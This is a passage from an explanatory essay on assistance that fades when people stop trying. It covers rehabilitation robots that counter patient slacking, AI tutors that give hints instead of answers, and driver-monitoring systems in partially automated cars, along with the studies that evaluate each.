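The forces stop changing when each gains as much as it loses, which means φa = gx and ψh = kx. If the robot's force does not decay, then φ = 0 and the first equation requires x = 0. The second then requires h = 0, so the forces can settle only when the robot carries the whole arm.

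Suppose g = k = 0.5, ψ = 0.1 and φ = 0, and both forces start at zero. After the first movement, the patient and the robot each supply half the weight and the error is gone. The patient's force then decays to 0.45, while the robot's stays at 0.50. Both add 0.025 in response to the resulting error, but the patient's force also decays again, so the robot's rises to 0.525 while the patient's falls to 0.43. The robot keeps replacing some of the force the patient loses, and its own force doesn't decay. After 20 movements, the robot carries 79% of the arm's weight and the patient 19%.

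If the robot's force also decays, the load settles in the ratio

a/h = gψ/(kφ).

If the robot and patient respond equally to error, with φ = 0.2 and ψ = 0.1, the robot supplies half as much force as the patient, so the patient carries two thirds of the load they support together. The table gives the final shares for several decay rates φ, with g = k = 0.5 and ψ = 0.1.

| Robot's decay per movement (φ) | Robot carries | Patient carries | Unsupported |
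|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 59% | 12% |
| No robot | – | 83% | 17% |

When the robot's force decays faster, the patient does more of the work, but the arm also hangs lower. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and they exaggerate the error. Pneu-WREX's spring-like force rose by about 109 newtons per metre of error, so a 2 cm error produced roughly 2 newtons, or 5% of the weight of a typical arm.

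The same equations explain why more impaired patients received more support. Suppose a weaker patient responds to errors only a fifth as strongly, so that k = 0.1. With φ = 0.2, the robot's share rises from 29% to 56%, although nobody has told it that this patient is weaker. The unsupported part also rises, from 12% to 22%, but without the robot it would be 50%.

### Letting go faster than the person

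Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, had already derived a rule for how quickly a robot should reduce its help. They created an artificial impairment in ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. Whenever the left leg swung forward, a robot pushed it upwards with a peak force of about 6% of body weight, which made the person step too high. Walkers normally learn to cancel such a push within tens of steps. If the push then stops without warning, they step too low for a while, and the researchers used this after-effect to measure how much each person had learned.

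The same robot could also help by cancelling part of its own upward push. Emken and colleagues chose the amount of help that minimised a weighted sum of the squared step error and the squared helping force. The solution has the same form as the equation for a above, plus a term for the impairment itself. The fraction of its force that the robot keeps from one step to the next is

f_R = f_H / (1 + λK²),

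where f_H is the fraction the walker keeps, K is the stiffness of the leg and λ is the weight placed on the robot's force. If λ is positive, f_R must be smaller than f_H, so the robot has to relax faster than the person does. In earlier experiments, walkers had kept 76% of their corrective force per step on average. With the researchers' values of K = 3.0 and λ = 0.1, the robot should keep 40%.

With this robot, walkers made much smaller errors when the push began, and its help declined as they learned. But the help never quite reached zero, partly because the robot treated ordinary variation in step height as error. The researchers therefore made it largely ignore deviations within three standard deviations of each person's usual step. Help then faded to zero for all ten walkers, and their after-effects did not differ significantly from those after practice without help.

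Four of the walkers also tried a robot that kept 90% of its force from one step to the next, so it reduced its force more slowly than the average person does. It eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the after-effects shrank significantly. These walkers could have learned the task, but the robot left little of the push for them to adapt to.

The slow decay may be only part of the explanation. The term for the impairment added opposing force at every step, regardless of the error. With the published parameters, that term alone would build up to about 21% of the impairment if the robot keeps 40% of its force from one step to the next, but to about 126% if it keeps 90%. With one walker, the robot settled above 100%, which would not be expected if it responded only to errors. The one-dimensional version, which omits this term, has no sharp threshold, and a robot that relaxes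 half as fast as the patient still leaves the patient 31% of the load.

People also differ in how quickly they relax. The average of 76% had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so a rate that challenges one person may let another slack off. Emken and colleagues suggest estimating the parameters for each person.

### Slacking as a best response

Game theory leads to the same division of the load. In *Rehabilitation as a game*, Parodi, Viola and colleagues treat the robot and the patient as players who share the goal of getting the hand to the target but each prefer to use less force. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own.

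In the simplest version, the robot minimises x² + r_R a² and the patient minimises x² + r_H h², where r_R and r_H are the penalties each places on their own force. The robot's best choice is a = x/r_R, and the patient's is h = x/r_H. If the robot's penalty is twice the patient's, the patient carries two thirds of the supported load, as in the example with φ = 0.2. The decay rate divided by the response to error, φ/g, therefore acts as a penalty on the robot's force. A robot without decay behaves as though this penalty were zero and does all the work.

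Slacking is then the patient's best response to a robot that helps a lot, much as the partner's best effort fell when the helper became more able in the first model of help as a substitute. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the robot must be "lazier" than the patient. This laziness is artificial, since a motor doesn't need to save its strength. The designer creates it by programming a high penalty on force, which commits the robot to doing less without the courage that Buchanan's Samaritan needed to refuse help.

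The controller has had only a very limited test so far. A healthy person reached for targets 10 cm away with a robot that placed either a low or a high penalty on its own force. With the high penalty, the robot used less force and the movements were more crooked. This confirms that the penalty changes how much the robot helps, but it does not show that a patient would work harder or recover better.

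### Help that follows errors

Pneu-WREX and the treadmill robot provide fading help. They respond to how well the movement is going, without measuring how hard the person is trying. If a patient tries as hard as possible and still can't lift the arm, the error is large, so the robot keeps lifting. If the robot required visible effort first, the same patient might get no help.

Other rehabilitation robots measure effort. Some wait until the patient pushes hard enough, or until electrodes on the skin pick up enough muscle activity, and then complete the movement. *Review of control strategies* warns that patients can do just enough to trigger the robot and then "ride" it. Other robots supply force in proportion to muscle activity throughout the movement, so trying harder brings more help. But a patient with a very weak signal gets little help, and the robot may move the wrong way if a patient's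 muscles fire in an abnormal pattern. The readings also change with sweat and electrode placement, so therapists have to recalibrate the system for every session.

One controller for the Lokomat, a robot that moves patients' legs on a treadmill, does the opposite and guides the legs more firmly when it detects less effort. This protects patients who are too weak to contribute, but it also gives extra help to those who hold back when they could do more.

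A robot that responds to errors can also end up doing the work for someone who could do more. In one part of the 2008 experiment, the researchers told patients to relax for the first five back-and-forth movements. The robot learned to hold up their arms and moved them between the targets with only slightly larger errors, because the researchers had set the decay so that even a passive arm would reach the target. Once the patients started trying, the robot with decay reduced its support by an amount that depended on their ability, while the robot without decay kept supplying nearly the same force.

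Fading help therefore reduces slacking because the patient still wants to follow the target and responds when the arm sags. It does little for a patient who doesn't mind the error. In the equations, a patient who could lift but doesn't care has the same small k as one who cares but can't lift, so both receive the same support. This is useful if the main aim is never to abandon a weak patient, but a drawback if many patients are idle by choice. Fading help would also work poorly for the brother in the savings example, because he valued the help itself, whereas most patients would presumably rather move their own arm than have it moved.

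Designers also have to be careful about treating the amount of help as a sign of effort. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* reports that help based on the smoothness of movement did not increase over five trials with two patients, and takes this as evidence that they stayed as active as they were at the start. That inference is reasonable for patients whose ability stays the same over a short session. Over weeks, however, steady help could also mean that a patient was getting stronger and trying less.

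### Whether patients recover better

The 2008 experiment measured force and error, and Wolbrecht and colleagues say they did not test whether the robot improved recovery. The case for making patients work harder rests on the belief that effort drives the brain changes that restore movement. This belief is plausible and widely held, but the trials give it only modest support.

In the newest review, *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026) looked for randomised trials whose groups did similar training but received different amounts or kinds of robotic help. Nine trials, with 272 stroke survivors, reported Fugl-Meyer scores. On average, the groups classed as experimental improved by 0.43 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.86). The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty.

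We can learn little about fading help from the average across trials, because the experimental group received more help than the comparison group in some trials and better-adapted help in others. The individual trials are more informative, so the table gives the average gain in Fugl-Meyer points for five of them.

| Help tested | Compared with | People | Gain with tested help | Gain with comparison |
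|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only as needed | Constant guidance | 38 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Only as needed | No help | 19 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| High | Low | 30 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| In every session | In half the sessions | 13 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Powered support | Spring support | 19 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The first row, a 2019 trial by Cho and Song, is the closest to a test of fading help. Patients practised reaching for 40 minutes, three days a week for six weeks, and those who got help only as needed gained twice as much as the others. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true advantage is plausibly between 0.3 and 3.7 points. All the patients were mildly impaired, and such patients have the most to lose from help they don't need. The result may not carry over to people who would need nearly full support from either robot.

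Two smaller trials in the review addressed the same question. In one, 14 people with chronic stroke practised reaching while a device supported the weight of the arm. Those given progressively changing support gained more speed, strength and reach than those given full support throughout. The other trial, in 14 people with spinal cord injuries, found no significant difference between help as needed and fixed help that the patient triggered.

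Choudhuri and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the robot's help, so they excluded trials in which one group had to participate more actively than the other. That suits their purpose but leaves out some of the evidence most relevant to slacking. They kept the trial in the first row, although help as needed is meant to make patients participate more. The two-point advantage in that trial could therefore come from greater effort or from help that was better matched to each movement.

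*Robotic Assistance for Training Finger Movement Using a Hebbian Model* (2017) compared high and low help while deliberately controlling the number and size of patients' movements and the effort they exerted. The small difference in gains shows that plentiful help need not hold patients back if they keep trying, but this trial also can't show what happens when help makes them stop.

Evidence that slacking slows recovery is mostly indirect. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the therapy it was compared with, and he links both to a lack of effort. One used an early version of the Lokomat that did nothing to prevent slacking, and in the other a robot moved passive patients' wrists. *Technologies and combination therapies for enhancing movement training* describes a Lokomat trial of 48 people with chronic stroke. Those who trained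 with the robot improved their walking speed about half as much as those whom therapists helped by hand. Slacking may explain this, but the robot also made every step nearly the same, and people may need some variation to learn.

*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* reports an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti, who estimated from training data how much each patient slacked. Patients who slacked more had smaller gains on the Fugl-Meyer scale. Slacking may have slowed their recovery, but it may also be that patients with poorer prospects slacked more.

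In 2008, Wolbrecht and colleagues proposed a better test, in which two groups would train on the same robot with different decay rates. Both groups would make almost the same movements, the same number of times, but one would supply more of the force. None of the 13 trials that Choudhuri and colleagues reviewed did this. *Comparison of 3D, Assist-as-Needed Robotic Arm/Hand Movement Training*, a later study from Wolbrecht's laboratory, tested Pneu-WREX against conventional exercises at a table, but the two differ in too many ways to show what the decay contributes.

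Even a well-chosen decay rate would solve only part of the problem. Reinkensmeyer estimates that about 30% of patients get a clinically significant benefit from robotic therapy. He and his colleagues have found that people who can't sense their finger positions well gain little from intensive hand training with a robot. This may be because they can't feel the result of their effort well enough to learn from it.

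### What the patient gives up

The most direct drawback of fading help is less accurate movement. An error of up to 2 cm is harmless when the patient is chasing a dot on a screen, but it could matter with a hot drink. The version whose help doesn't fade would better suit a person who wants a robot to help at mealtimes and doesn't want to practise.

In the one-dimensional version, the weaker patient is left with nearly twice as much unsupported weight as the stronger one, so the patients who can do least also make the largest errors. The robot still helps them, but the decay in its assistance makes their practice less successful. Designers can reduce this effect by slowing the decay, but patients who could do more will then slack more.

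Repeated failure can be discouraging. *Review of control strategies* quotes a stroke patient who asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" In the trial of high and low help, patients succeeded on about 82% of attempts with high help and 55% with low help. Choudhuri and colleagues report that high help tended to increase motivation, particularly among the more severely impaired. A robot that withdraws help too quickly could therefore lead patients to practice less overall, and a patient who gives up the exercises altogether loses more than one who slacks during them.

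Patients who lift more of their arm's weight themselves will probably tire sooner. Wolbrecht and colleagues did not measure fatigue, but their robot could adapt to it, since a tired arm sags and the robot responds within the same movement. A fixed schedule that cut support by a set amount each week would give the patient the same help on a bad day as on a good one.

Keeping errors small can slow learning too. Emken and colleagues point out that healthy people adapt faster when a robot briefly makes their errors larger. They recommend help that gradually fades mainly for tasks in which large errors are dangerous or discouraging, such as walking, where a large error can cause a fall.

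## Learners whose AI gives answers or holds them back

A pupil doing fractions, like a patient relearning to move an arm, needs the practice more than the result. Most chatbots will do the whole exercise in seconds for anyone who asks. Some developers have built tutors that give hints but withhold the answer, and researchers have tested both kinds.

### Fractions after the chatbot is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems. Some had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did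 the same last three problems alone.

Participants could skip any problem by pressing a button. Their pay didn't depend on how many they solved, and wrong answers weren't penalized, so someone who was stuck could guess and lose only time. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability. But skipping probably depends partly on ability, because it saved time without reducing pay, and it saved more time for people who found fractions hard. People who had learned less from the first 12 problems might skip more even if they were just as willing to work.

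The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows results for the last three problems, after the AI was removed.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
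| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment (p = .24).

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 26% of those working alone but only 3% of those with the AI, which could give the right answers to people who didn't know fractions. The AI group therefore kept about 44 people who would have been excluded if they had worked alone. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 75%, and the difference between the groups disappears.

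Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and corrected it in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems beforehand. That experiment's six-point difference is the better estimate, and it amounts to roughly one fewer correct answer for every six people.

Skipping explains less than half of the gap between the two groups. Of the problems they attempted, people who had used the AI solved about 79%, and people who had worked alone solved about 83%. Those who worked alone had practised more, which may account for much of the gap without any lasting loss of motivation. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation. They lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody checked whether the effect persisted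 the next day.

### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, participants with the AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the results of people who never had the AI.

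Participants chose how to use the AI, and the choice may reflect what they were like beforehand, so this is weaker evidence for hints than it looks. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI at all, solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone. Neither group had practised with AI help, so the AI can hardly have caused the difference. Those who chose not to use it were probably better at fractions or keener from the start, even though the groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems.

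We can roughly correct for this by assuming that 12% of the people without AI were equally strong solvers. The rest of that group would then have solved about 75%, while people who used the AI, for answers or hints, solved 68%. By this estimate, the average harm to users is about seven points, smaller than the 12-point gap between people who asked for answers and the whole group without AI.

### A chatbot and a tutor in the same school

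A fairer comparison randomly assigns people to get answers or hints. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high school pupils in mathematics classes. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI.

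Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but they did no better than the group that had practised without AI.

The two versions differed in accuracy as well as in what they held back. The instructions for GPT Tutor included the correct solution to each problem, while GPT Base often made mistakes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, pupils copied GPT Base's flawed answers without understanding the material. Some of GPT Tutor's advantage may come from its accuracy. But errors can't fully explain the harm, since the AI in the fraction experiments had the correct solutions.

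Students on a mathematical proof course showed a similar difference between practice and test results. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 75 of 153 students early access to an AI support system. Those students scored about 2.6 points higher on homework. On a midterm taken without AI, they scored an estimated 2.5 points lower after adjusting for an earlier exam, though chance could explain this difference. In both cases, using homework to measure the AI helper's usefulness would have led to the wrong conclusion.

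Other experiments have found that AI improves learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that access to AI during one study session raised later test scores by about a quarter of the gain from the session itself. It also pools 14 other studies and finds an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students whose instructors built AI tools to suit their own classes.

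The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. When pupils have to complete a worksheet, the AI's answers replace their effort. Students preparing for a test they will take alone still have to learn the material, and an explanation from the AI can make their studying more productive.

### Clicking through to the last hint

Designers of educational software faced this choice long before chatbots. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called it the assistance dilemma in 2007. Pupils miss out on practice if a tutor helps too much, and they get stuck or reinforce their own mistakes if it helps too little.

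Aleven and Koedinger worked on the Cognitive Tutors, which taught school mathematics and gave help in steps. The first hint might be a reminder of the goal, and the next might give the rule that applied. The last hint more or less stated the answer. They found that pupils who asked for help usually clicked straight through to the last hint and spent little time on the earlier ones.

Ryan Baker and colleagues studied this habit in 2004, along with the related habit of guessing until the software accepted an answer. Pupils who often did these things scored substantially lower on a later test than pupils with similar prior knowledge who never did. The comparison was not randomised, and Baker's group suspected that many of these pupils felt helpless or wanted mainly to get the answers right. Few of them seemed bored. Reading the last hint can still help pupils learn. In 2008 Benjamin Shih, Koedinger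 and Richard Scheines found that pupils who paused to think after seeing the answer tended to learn more, perhaps because they used it as a worked example.

Some designers added a delay of a few seconds between hints, but a determined pupil can wait it out. A required attempt is just as easy to get around, because the pupil can type any number. Rehabilitation robots that wait for a patient to push have the same weakness.

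In 2006 Baker's group tried a different response. When a pupil seemed to be exploiting their software, it set extra exercises on the material the pupil had bypassed, and an animated character looked displeased. Pupils exploited the software less, and those who received many extra exercises learned considerably more than pupils who behave this way usually do. The software responded to low effort without refusing anyone help, so a pupil it misjudged lost some time on exercises but could still get a hint.

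OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google offered similar modes for their general chatbots that year. These modes instruct the model to ask guiding questions and work through a problem in stages. At launch, they encouraged students to try first but did not require an attempt before giving the answer. Students chose the mode themselves and could switch it off if they wanted the answer. Such a mode suits a student who has asked for help to depend on effort, like the one in the earlier example who told her tutor not to give in, but it does little for other students.

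### A tutor that few pupils talked to

Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning organisation Khan Academy, also asks questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. All the pupils were behind in mathematics and attended remedial sessions during the school day. Pupils in randomly chosen grades spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software.

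Pupils with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year, which is close to what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. Among these pupils, those who mastered more skills also improved more on the test. Once the researchers accounted for mastery, the number of chats with Khanmigo did not help predict improvement.

Khanmigo may have contributed so little because pupils made little use of it. In the second year, nearly all pupils tried it at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with mathematics. Only one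 message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

It's hard to judge effort from such messages. A pupil who types "48" may be guessing, or may have worked out the answer and given exactly what the tutor asked for. Oreopoulos and Low could not tell which, even though they had every message and a record of the exercises.

The trial in *One Click Away* can't confirm a claim in news coverage that pupils largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. The claim is plausible, but no group had a version that gave answers. The effort of opening the chat doesn't seem to have kept pupils from using the tutor. When Khan Academy made the chat open by default in January 2026, the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote.

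Pupils often ignore educational software, whether or not it gives answers. *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* describes two trials with about 350 elementary school pupils who were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for at least an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes in one district and five in the other. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which human tutors encouraged pupils to use a literacy platform. Pupils used it more, but their achievement did not improve.

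Teachers may be able to get pupils to use AI tutors more by setting the work themselves. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona school district where teachers assigned problems on Goblins, a website whose AI tutor gives step-by-step help and can speak through a cartoon of the pupil's own teacher. Half of the 6,000 pupils did at least two problems a week and scored higher in mathematics at the end of the year than similar pupils who did fewer. However, the pupils who practised more may already have been more motivated. Only 6% used the site for half an hour a week or more.

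These results suggest a limit to what a tutor can achieve by withholding answers, because doing so keeps pupils from copying but doesn't make them want hints. In the fraction experiments, people relied on the AI too much, whereas pupils in Tennessee mostly did not consult the tutor on their screen, even after making mistakes.

### Making students wait

Access to an AI tutor can also be delayed for a fixed time. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test in which they earned money for correct answers. One group had an AI tutor throughout, a second got it after ten minutes of reading, and a third had only the text. Nobody could use the AI or the text during the test.

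Students who had the tutor from the start beat the text-only group by 0.34 standard deviations, while those who had to wait did not do significantly better than that group. Students with immediate access outscored those with delayed access by 0.21 standard deviations (p = .066), so the evidence that waiting did harm is only suggestive. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help, because students would read first and then ask better questions.

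Students who had the tutor from the start gradually used it more as they read. Those who had to wait sent many long questions as soon as it appeared, and Fischer and colleagues think this interrupted their studying. The delayed group also had ten fewer minutes with a useful tutor, which could explain the result even if the interruption did no harm. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a short wait would help someone doing homework, where the AI can produce the finished work. But it does show that designers can't assume making everyone try alone first will improve learning.

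A trial at the University of Maryland found that access to an AI tutor can also hurt students' performance. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran the trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors and reported it in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. In the full sample, the drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

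Participation here includes handing in assignments and taking quizzes. Students who do less of this will often get lower grades whether or not they have learned less, so participation and grades may partly measure the same thing. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. This fits the idea that the assistant replaced effort, although students who are working hard can also ask for explanations.

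Instructors could set the assistant to explain things directly or to act as a tutor. Because the researchers did not assign these settings at random, the trial doesn't test restricted help. With only 30 instructors, differences between them could also greatly affect the result.

### What holding back costs

Tutoring by asking questions takes longer than giving answers. When pupils in Tennessee did write to Khanmigo after a mistake, they typically sent three messages, and the average was more than six. The extra time may be worthwhile for someone learning fractions, but it is a nuisance for someone who only wants to scale a recipe, and both may type the same question.

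Students can also take their questions to another AI. OneTutor is an AI tutor for university courses, and bidt's *An AI tutor enters academia* reports that many of the students in its study used other generative AI alongside it. The report does not show that they turned to those tools because the tutor withheld answers, and none of the trials described here measured how many students do so for that reason. In Fischer and colleagues' Berlin experiment, students could not open any other website. A student at home can open another chatbot, so results from a supervised room probably overstate how much a restriction changes what students do.

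Holding back answers does the most harm to learners who can't get started without seeing how the problem is done. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment in which some of the 274 participants received worked solutions written by ChatGPT and others practised without help. Scores rose by 17% with the help and by less than 2% without it. In the Berlin experiment, the tutor was most useful to students who started with lower scores, so delaying its help may harm them most.

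In the Maryland results, however, access to the assistant lowered grades more than twice as much for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for other students. Less-prepared learners may need answers more and also lose more when answers replace their work, so a single rule for everyone will probably serve some of them badly.

In an invented example, a pupil learns 1 unit by solving an exercise with hints, 0.3 by reading a worked answer, and nothing by staying stuck. Out of 100 pupils whose tutor gives only hints, 50 solve the exercise, 30 get the answer from another chatbot, and 20 stay stuck. Together they learn 50 + 9 + 0 = 59 units. If the tutor had given everyone the answer and they had all relied on it, they would have learned 30.

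The pupils who left learn as much as they would have if the tutor had answered, so their leaving hurts the developer more than it hurts them. The 20 who are stuck lose 0.3 units each. The tutor could make up their loss, 6 units in total, by showing a worked solution after two failed attempts. But some of the 50 who can solve the exercise might then enter two wrong answers on purpose. Each of them would lose 0.7 units, so nine such pupils would cancel the gain. Their wrong answers might also look just like those of the stuck pupils.

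## Driver assistance that withdraws when the driver stops attending

Many cars can now steer, accelerate and brake for themselves on a motorway, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. Drivers using this partial automation are tempted to look away, as the partners of the nearly faultless robot inspector were, because doing so usually causes no harm. Unlike that robot, most of these cars monitor their users and warn those who seem inattentive. Some withdraw their help if the warnings fail, so millions of people already use a helper whose assistance depends on the effort it observes.

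### From a flashing light to a lockout

A car can detect a driver's attention only through outward signs. A sensor in the steering wheel registers the small turning force from a hand, or a camera follows the driver's eyes and head. If these signs are missing for too long, the car displays a message, then adds sounds, and may finally slow down. Some cars also lock the driver out of automated steering for a set time or for the rest of the trip.

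The table compares Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise in the versions that researchers and investigators examined. The Autopilot details come from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024). The BlueCruise details come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious crashes.

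| | Autopilot (2020 Tesla Model 3) | BlueCruise, hands-free mode (2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of attention | Turning force on the wheel | Gaze towards the windscreen |
| First warning | Message and flashing light | Message, usually with a chime, after 5 seconds of looking away |
| Later warnings | Red icon and increasingly insistent tones | Continuous sound and vibration |
| What ends the warning | Nudging the wheel or using certain controls | Looking ahead |
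| Last resort | Slowing down, then no automated steering for the rest of the drive | Braking to about 6 mph or to a stop |

Tesla's current system also tracks the driver's eyes and head, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and her co-authors work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research body. They studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a Tesla as their own car for a month. Together, they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. 98% of the warnings ended at the first stage, before any sound.

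Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage warnings rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated beyond the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The number of lockouts fell from nine to one. Anyone who counted only the escalated warnings would have concluded that the drivers were paying more attention.

The video suggests otherwise. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share they spent looking away from the road was 9 points higher. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended. They had apparently learned how long they could do something else before the car started to beep. But the researchers analysed only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, so their results don't show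 how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out deter misuse, since lockouts became rarer. That is plausible, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and nobody drove a car without the feature for comparison. Drivers also have to understand a lockout to learn from it, and three of the four who experienced one tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds.

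Lockouts don't seem to keep people from trusting a car too much, either. In a survey described in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 42% of regular Autopilot users and 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Torque News notes that Autopilot and Super Cruise were the two systems with lockouts, and that about 40% of their users said the system had switched off and would not come back on. Some had confused a brief suspension with a lockout. Drivers may trust Autopilot and Super Cruise more because those systems drive better, and the survey can't separate that from the effect of the safeguards.

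### One hand on the wheel

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 drivers near Boston who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system monitors turning force on the wheel. The researchers analysed about 8,600 miles of driving on motorway-type roads, with and without automation. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, which divided the drivers into three groups. The second update made the warnings more urgent, with a colour change and pulsing tones.

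The table shows the share of time that drivers spent on distracting tasks such as handling a phone or eating.

| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 12% | 17% | 6% | 19% |
| After the first update | 13% | 10% | 7% | 25% |
| After both updates | 15% | 19% | 32% | 34% |

The first two groups were initially more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, as people might be with a new helper they don't yet trust. They later became more distracted with it than without it. But the figures for their last two weeks with Pilot Assist come from only about an hour of driving in one group and 36 minutes in the other.

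The third group used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable. These drivers were distracted for about a third of that time, even though they had the most urgent warnings. The warnings may still have helped, because the group also drove more and had training that stressed the system's benefits. They had both hands off the wheel for only 2% of the time with Pilot Assist, so the sensor could detect little of their distraction. They nearly always did what the car required, even while using a phone or eating with the other hand.

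### A driver rated as attentive

A camera comes closer to measuring attention, but drivers can satisfy it with little attention to the road. In February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked ahead three times, for about one second in total, and otherwise looked at the navigation screen. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

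It did so because any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look at the road only 4% of the time and never receive a warning. This driver had received two warnings, one 29 seconds and one 8 seconds before the crash, and had evidently looked up each time. NTSB investigators calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

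The driver probably did not know how much his attention mattered. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles by design, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and cause the car to brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual does not specifically say this. Ford also would not have expected the emergency braking to respond at that speed in the dark.

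A second Ford hit and killed two people in Philadelphia a week later. Its driver had been drinking, was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and was probably using her phone. The camera recorded her as looking ahead. When investigators recreated her position, they found that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight.

Other drivers deliberately fool the sensor, usually by faking a hand on the wheel or an attentive face. This is free riding, much like a pupil giving a meaningless answer to unlock the next hint. Better sensors can make it harder, but they help less with someone like the San Antonio driver, who kept looking up but never long enough to notice the danger. Even a driver who looks ahead for a long time may not take in the road, just as the students searched whole circuit boards and still missed the defects.

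### What US regulators found

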